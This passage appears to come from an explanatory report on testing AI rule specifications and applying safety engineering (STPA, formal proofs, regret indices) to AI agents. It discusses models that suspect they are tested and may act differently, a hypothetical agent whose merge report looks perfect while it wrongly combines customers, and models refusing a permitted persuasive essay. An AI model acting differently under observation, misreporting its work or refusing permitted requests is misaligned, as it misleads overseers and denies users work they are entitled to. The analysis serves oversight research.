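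*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to repair unclear rules automatically, based on how legislators and agencies revise unclear laws. A panel of models applies a rule to real conversations, and when the models' judgements about what it requires differ, a program rewrites the rule to reduce the disagreement. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the panel's judgements became more consistent.

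Consistency is a reasonable goal for a rule whose writers know what they meant, but the program could also achieve it by stating the wrong meaning clearly. In OpenAI's public-input study, the automatic drafts at least had to bring the Spec closer to what people had preferred. A program judged only on agreement among models has no such outside standard, so somebody who knows the rule's purpose should read each rewrite.

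Dilemmas are also limited as tests because the results can depend heavily on whether a model may decline to choose. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to rank values in the abstract, then compared the rankings with the models' choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. When the abstract questions allowed "depends" or "equal preference", models gave these answers at least 48% of the time, and their remaining preferences matched their choices in the dilemmas much better. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. But when the dilemmas allowed these answers too, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below.

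A test that makes a model choose can therefore make it appear to have a priority it doesn't have. This is less of a problem in the stress test because its models could answer freely, including by asking a question or offering a compromise. Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of 16 values into its instructions, and this often made its choices match the ranking less closely. Training a model on a ranking might have a different effect, but the result suggests that anyone who hopes to settle conflicts between rules by adding a list of priorities would need to test whether models follow it.

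### When every reader makes the same mistake

The stress test relies on disagreement between models, so it can miss a sentence that every model misreads in the same way. Engineers faced a similar problem with *N-version programming*, in which several teams write separate programs from the same requirements and the system takes a majority vote. The vote protects against errors only if the programs usually fail on different inputs. Some engineers assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently.

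John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked separately, using the same requirements, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 130 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake, and others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers could not calculate the benefit of extra versions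 by assuming independence, but they did not conclude that extra versions were useless.

Language models have more in common than those students did. They learn from much of the same text, and developers often train one model on the judgements of another. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose each of five models misreads an unclear sentence 20% of the time. In the first case below, they do so independently. In the second, 15% of unclear sentences contain a phrase that misleads all five, and each model misreads about 6% of the others independently:

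| | Independent mistakes | Partly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Each model misreads the sentence | 20% | 20% |
| The models disagree, so a person looks at it | 67% | 22% |
| All five misread it, and nobody notices | 0.03% | 15% |

A developer who tested the models one at a time could not tell these two cases apart. Counting disagreements would not help much either, because the second case produces fewer of them, which makes the document look clearer.

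Some evidence suggests that real models are closer to the second case. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Because these questions had known answers, the figure may not carry over exactly to interpretations of a rule.

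In one such case from the stress test, all of OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges thought this broke the Spec's rule about presenting any point of view on request, and the Spec included a similar example in which a model should help a tobacco company. The refusal is defensible, but then the Spec should permit it. Because the models all refused, looking for disagreement between them would not have revealed this case. The judges caught it only because they compared the answers with the Spec's text and read the rule differently from how OpenAI's models apparently had.

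Judge models from several companies are therefore better than one, but they are all still language models. People who did not write the document can misread it in ways the models do not, so they are useful even if they are slower and less thorough. The document's writers could also record what they intend in each difficult situation before they see any model's answer. If the models then all agree on a different answer, the writers will know that their wording has failed.

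Developers could also measure the problem by inserting 50 contradictions and ambiguities into a copy of the specification and counting how many the judges find, as Schneider, Tsai and Martin did with their teams. This would test only the judges, because the models giving the answers would have learned from the original specification. Developers would also learn little about real flaws unless the planted ones resembled them, and flaws that nobody can see are the hardest to imitate.

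### Models that suspect a test

Models sometimes suspect that they are being tested. This doesn't necessarily change their behavior, but it makes good results harder to trust. Boeing had a similar problem with the 737 MAX, because the guidance on how quickly pilots react came from tests in which the pilots knew which fault to expect. A current model would probably suspect that the stress test's dilemmas were tests, since few real users ask for a story that makes shoplifting look exciting and insist that it contain no moral lesson.

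If a model suspects it is being tested, a scenario is less useful for predicting what the model will do. The suspicion matters less when developers want to know what a rule requires. They can ask a model to apply the rule's text to a situation and explain its reasoning, and a person can check that explanation against the text, which is the same whether or not the model suspects a test. The model might still give a misleading interpretation on purpose, but a reader could see it and object.

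Looking for disagreement between models falls between checking a document and checking behaviour, because it uses the models' behaviour to find problems in the document. Suppose a rule about risky information is unclear, and in ordinary use some models answer a chemist's question while others refuse. If all the models suspect a test and decide to be careful, they will all refuse, and the disagreement will disappear even though the rule is still unclear. Suspicion of being tested therefore mainly weakens checks on behaviour, but it also weakens any document check that relies on models behaving naturally.

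Developers can avoid part of this problem by looking at real use. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute describes oversight as auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A model's suspicion that it is being tested undermines audits more than the other two. If a deployed model helps one chemist but refuses another who asks for nearly the same thing, developers can learn without staging a test that a rule may need clearer wording.

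## Hazard analysis and formal requirements for AI systems

Hazard analysis starts from the harm, whereas scenario testing starts from a written rule and searches for situations in which it works badly. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed a hazard analysis method called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which engineers have used on aircraft, cars and railways. Older methods focus mostly on the effects of part failures, but STPA also covers accidents in which the equipment works as designed, like those at Warsaw and Überlingen.

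### The four steps

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, summarise the method before applying it to AI:

1. The analysts name the *losses* that people want to avoid, such as a death or a leak of private data. They then list the *hazards*, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss, and decide where the system ends. A roofing company can put a fence along the edge of the roof it is repairing, but not along the neighbour's.
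2. They draw who controls what. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. It sends commands to whatever it controls and gets feedback in return. Its commands depend on its *process model*, the information or beliefs it has about the thing it controls.
3. They go through the commands one by one and ask when each would be unsafe to give or to withhold. They also ask whether it could come too early or too late, or last for the wrong length of time.
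4. They work out how each unsafe command could come about, for example through missing feedback or a false process model, and write constraints to prevent it.

### An agent that edits customer records

Suppose a furniture company lets an AI agent tidy its customer database. The losses to avoid are sending goods to the wrong person and revealing one customer's details to another. One hazard is a record that mixes two people's details.

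An employee gives the agent instructions, and the agent sends commands to the database. An administrator can suspend the agent's access and restore old data. Drawing this reveals a weakness straight away, because the employee's only feedback is the agent's own summary of its work. Here is the third step for two of the commands:

| Command | Unsafe to withhold | Unsafe to give | Unsafe timing |
|---|---|---|---|
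| The agent merges two records | A customer has two records, and staff use the one with the old address | The records belong to different people | The agent merges them while a colleague is editing one |
| The administrator suspends the agent | The agent continues to make bad merges | The agent is halfway through correcting an error | The administrator acts after the last good backup has expired |

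The merging of two different people's records illustrates the fourth step. A father and son have the same name and address. When the employee asks the agent to remove duplicates, it merges the two men's records along with many others. It reports that it has removed 412 duplicates, as the employee hoped. A test that counted the remaining duplicates would give the agent a perfect score. When the son complains that his sofa was delivered to his father's holiday home, customer service corrects the order but doesn't tell the administrator, because nobody has asked it to.

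The analysts might write three constraints:

- The agent must not merge two records until an employee has compared them and confirmed that they belong to the same person.
- The database must keep both original records for 90 days after a merge.
- Customer service must report suspected bad merges to the administrator, who must suspend merging the same day.

Only the first constrains the agent, and it depends on the environment assumption that someone with 412 pairs to compare will look at each one properly. Uber made a similar assumption about its operator in Tempe. The second requires less of people's attention and limits the damage if the employee approves everything without looking.

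### What analysts found in AI systems

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three AI systems: an alert that predicts sepsis in premature babies, an insulin pump that adjusts its own doses, and tools that generate storyboard images. For the sepsis alert, they identified the hazard that a clinician might trust or misread an imperfect warning and misdiagnose a baby. An audit of the model alone could have found its accuracy acceptable and missed this hazard.

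They also noticed that the control diagram depends on hospital policy. Doctors are in control if they may ignore the alert, but the alert in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it. They found that retraining or updating a model can make existing safeguards inadequate. Waymo's August 2025 release later caused this kind of problem with school buses.

The researchers checked their hazards against published work and with experts, but not against incidents. Checking against incidents would have been difficult for the alert and the pump because both were still in development. None of their cases involved an agent like the one in the furniture company.

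*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyses a hypothetical agent that helps with research inside an AI company and might leak the company's secrets. Other researchers had already outlined a *safety case* for this scenario, meaning a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. Mylius identified causes that the outline had not made explicit. Security staff might detect a problem but lack the authority to stop the agent while managers want the work finished. The system might also send a command to reset the agent without checking that the reset worked.

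The outline was not meant to be complete, so it was easy to improve on. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes, and recommends a trial on a real system. The authority problem is still a good example of what testing a model would not reveal, because it concerns the company's staff.

The closest thing to evidence about real incidents comes from outside AI. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. Google concluded that finding the defects earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good result for a small effort, but Google made the judgement in hindsight, which Johnson and Holloway warn about.

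A fairer test would give analysts a description of an AI system as it stood before an incident, without telling them what happened, and then check whether their list of hazards included the cause. It would also count the hazards listed, since a very long list would include almost any cause. None of these studies of AI did this.

Many companies might not even try STPA. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewees liked STPA's structure, but one product manager thought it was so far from the industry's engineering culture that companies would have to change their incentives dramatically. A research scientist had found it very difficult to get colleagues to write down a model of an entire machine-learning system, which STPA's second step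 requires.

### Dobbe's case for system safety

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, who worked on the three case studies, thinks AI researchers often confuse safety with reliability. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), he argues that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Facial recognition can work perfectly and still help a government persecute a minority. An airliner can fly safely with an unreliable weather forecast, because its pilots get new measurements during the flight and know how to respond to surprises. His *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies seven lessons from Leveson's work to AI.

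Dobbe is right that nobody can establish a system's safety by examining the model alone. But the model's reliability matters more when fewer people can intervene. An insulin pump that sets its own doses has no operator to correct it, so a better model would make patients safer even if nothing else changed.

### Goals, obstacles and regret

Another approach starts from the system's goals. In the method van Lamsweerde developed with Emmanuel Letier, engineers break a goal into smaller goals, ask what could obstruct each one, and decide how the system should respond. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) extends this method to AI agents. Under this proposal, engineers decide before deployment when an agent may carry on, when it should switch to a more cautious action, and when it must hand over to a person. To find the difficult situations, they hold workshops and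 ask, "How could the system succeed functionally but fail ethically or safely?"

The boundaries depend on an index of *regret*, an estimate of how likely it is that another available action would have been better:

index = P × S / T, up to a maximum of 1

P rises with the number of times the agent has recently prompted the user. S is higher when the user responds slowly, refuses or gives up. T is the user's remaining trust, which starts at 1 and falls as regret accumulates. In one example, an elderly person takes 15 seconds to respond to a medication reminder instead of the expected five. After two unanswered prompts, the index is 0.135 × 1.58 / 0.8, or about 0.27. After five, with trust down to 0.6, it is about 0.56. When the index reaches 0.6, the agent has to take protective action, and above a higher threshold it calls a person for help. The index can trigger an intervention without "surprise",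 a separate signal that something unexpected has happened.

When the agent used regret as well as the surprise signal, none of 100 simulated runs ended in a "silent failure", compared with 96% when it relied on the surprise signal alone. The sensor behind the surprise signal had frozen in this scenario, so the simpler design had little chance of succeeding. The result shows that a second source of information helps when the first one fails, but not that regret is the right second source.

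The researchers also applied the index to recorded attempts by seven language models at 208 harmful tasks. The share of tasks blocked rose from 84.1% to 90.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 95.5% to 100% for GPT-OSS-120B. The share barely changed for the other five. According to the results table, the two models that improved were the only two scored by whether they used harmful tools. For the others, a program searched the replies for phrases such as "I cannot". The difference between the models may come partly from the scoring. The reported results cover only harmful tasks, so a rule that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

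Almohammadi and colleagues present this as early evidence of feasibility. They used no data from deployed agents and no real incidents. The index would also need different inputs for the furniture company, because an agent that merges records without prompting anyone gives nobody a chance to respond slowly or refuse. The workshop question would be more useful there than the formula.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

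Some researchers hope to replace much of this judgement with proof. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and colleagues set out a three-part plan called Guaranteed Safe AI. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system will meet the specification in that world model, or a limit on the probability that it won't.

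Proofs are attractive because they cover every situation in the model, and an AI system can't invalidate them by behaving differently when it detects signs of a test. Developers might not need to understand the network, because they could check each program or action it proposes before it takes effect. The plan relies on AI to do much of the modelling and proving, which looks more realistic now than in 2024.

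Nobody can yet prove much about how a frontier model will behave in general, but engineers can prove things about the software around a model or the code it writes. At the furniture company, they could prove that the database keeps the original records for 90 days, because programmers wrote the database's rules. They could not prove in the same way that the agent merges records only when they belong to the same person, because the database doesn't record that there are two men at that address.

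This is the main objection to the plan. In Zave and Jackson's terms, a proof does not validate W or R, and the risk that one of them is wrong can easily be larger than the risk the proof rules out. Suppose a proof limits the chance of serious harm to one in a million if the world model is right. If there is a 2% chance that the model is wrong in some important way, and a 10% chance of harm in that case, the total risk is about one in 500. Tightening the proven limit to one in a billion would hardly change that total.

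The plan's supporters accept that a guarantee holds only relative to the world model, but reply that the model doesn't have to be complete. It can be cautious and allow for several possibilities where the facts are uncertain, so that the proof has to hold for all of them. The system can also check the model's predictions against what happens and switch to a safe fallback if they differ. For the specification, Bengio and colleagues have suggested using a separate AI system that does not act on its own. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action breaks any plausible interpretation of the safety rules, and block the action if that probability was too high.

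These replies only partly solve the problem. A cautious model would account for the chance that two matching records belong to different people, so it would block most correct merges as well as the bad one. Considering every plausible interpretation helps only if someone, or some system, has thought of the right one. A fallback also has to be safe, unlike Ariane 5's rule for shutting down its inertial units.

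The plan is more convincing for the software that limits an agent's actions than for the agent's effects on people. It also makes hazard analysis more important, because someone has to decide which properties are worth proving.

### From plain English to formal requirements

Before engineers can prove anything about a constraint, they have to write it in a form that has only one meaning. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) proposes a tool called REACT to help with this. A language model rewrites an English requirement as several candidates in restricted English, each with a single meaning. The tool finds situations in which the candidates differ and shows them to an engineer, who accepts or rejects each situation until one candidate is left. Software then translates that candidate into logic, looks for conflicts with other requirements and generates tests.

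Suppose the furniture company had written simply that the agent must not merge records without an employee's approval. This could mean one approval for each pair or one for the whole job. The tool might describe a morning on which an employee approves the job once and the agent merges 412 pairs. If the engineer rejects that, the remaining version looks like this in logic:

□(merge(*a*, *b*) → approved(*a*, *b*))

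The symbol □ means "at all times", so whenever the agent merges records *a* and *b*, an employee must already have approved that pair.

A tool like this might have helped with Mars Polar Lander, whose loss Mavridou and colleagues cite as an example of the damage requirements errors can cause. An engineer shown the two possible readings of the lander's 40-metre rule could have objected to the wrong one. But the tool could not have accounted for the false signals from the legs unless somebody had supplied that information. REACT is also still an idea, and its designers have not published an evaluation of it.

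Language models can help with hazard analysis too. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy on analyses that engineers and researchers had built for real systems. This could save a lot of time, since much of the third step is asking the same questions about every command. The result is weaker evidence that models can find what people miss, because if the engineers' analysis serves as the answer key, a model that repeats their omissions will score well.

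The person who makes the final choice can also miss errors. If a language model offers four interpretations and none is right, a busy engineer may pick the closest one. As with scenario tests, writing down the intended behaviour before reading the interpretations would help.

### Tasks that nobody listed

STPA begins with a system that has a boundary and known controllers. A general-purpose model has no obvious boundary or controllers, because people use it for tasks its developers never listed. In 2022, practitioners interviewed by Rismani and colleagues asked how STPA would work for a language model with no defined application or many different ones.

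Dobbe treats it as a reason to be wary of the models rather than the method. He calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron and recommends simpler systems for many safety-critical uses. The sepsis alert, for instance, used linear regression, one of the simplest methods in statistics. His advice is good when a simpler system can do the job, but less helpful to a company that wants an agent because its office work is varied.

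Rismani and colleagues faced the same difficulty with the image generators. They found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary to analyse, so they drew one around producing and publishing a particular storyboard. Within that boundary, they could identify who wrote the prompt, which filters applied and who decided to publish. Under ISO 21448, car makers similarly restrict where an automated car may drive.

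An agent's permissions can also provide a boundary. If the furniture company's agent can only read, edit and merge records, the analysts can go through those commands without predicting every request employees will make. This works much less well if the agent can also run any program it writes, because that single command has an almost unlimited range of effects. The company could remove that permission, but the agent would then be less useful.

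Chatbots are harder still, because a chatbot's only command may be to send a reply, and most of the harm depends on what the reader does next. Analysts can't list every unsafe reply, but they can analyse how the developer controls the model. OpenAI, for example, decides when to release an update and gets feedback from tests, staff and users. With GPT-4o, an analyst could have asked when releasing an update would be unsafe, and whether OpenAI would learn this from its feedback in time. Those questions were narrow enough to ask without knowing what 500 million people would type. The relevance of users' ratings is easy to see now, but nobody knows whether an analyst would have noticed it in early April 2025.
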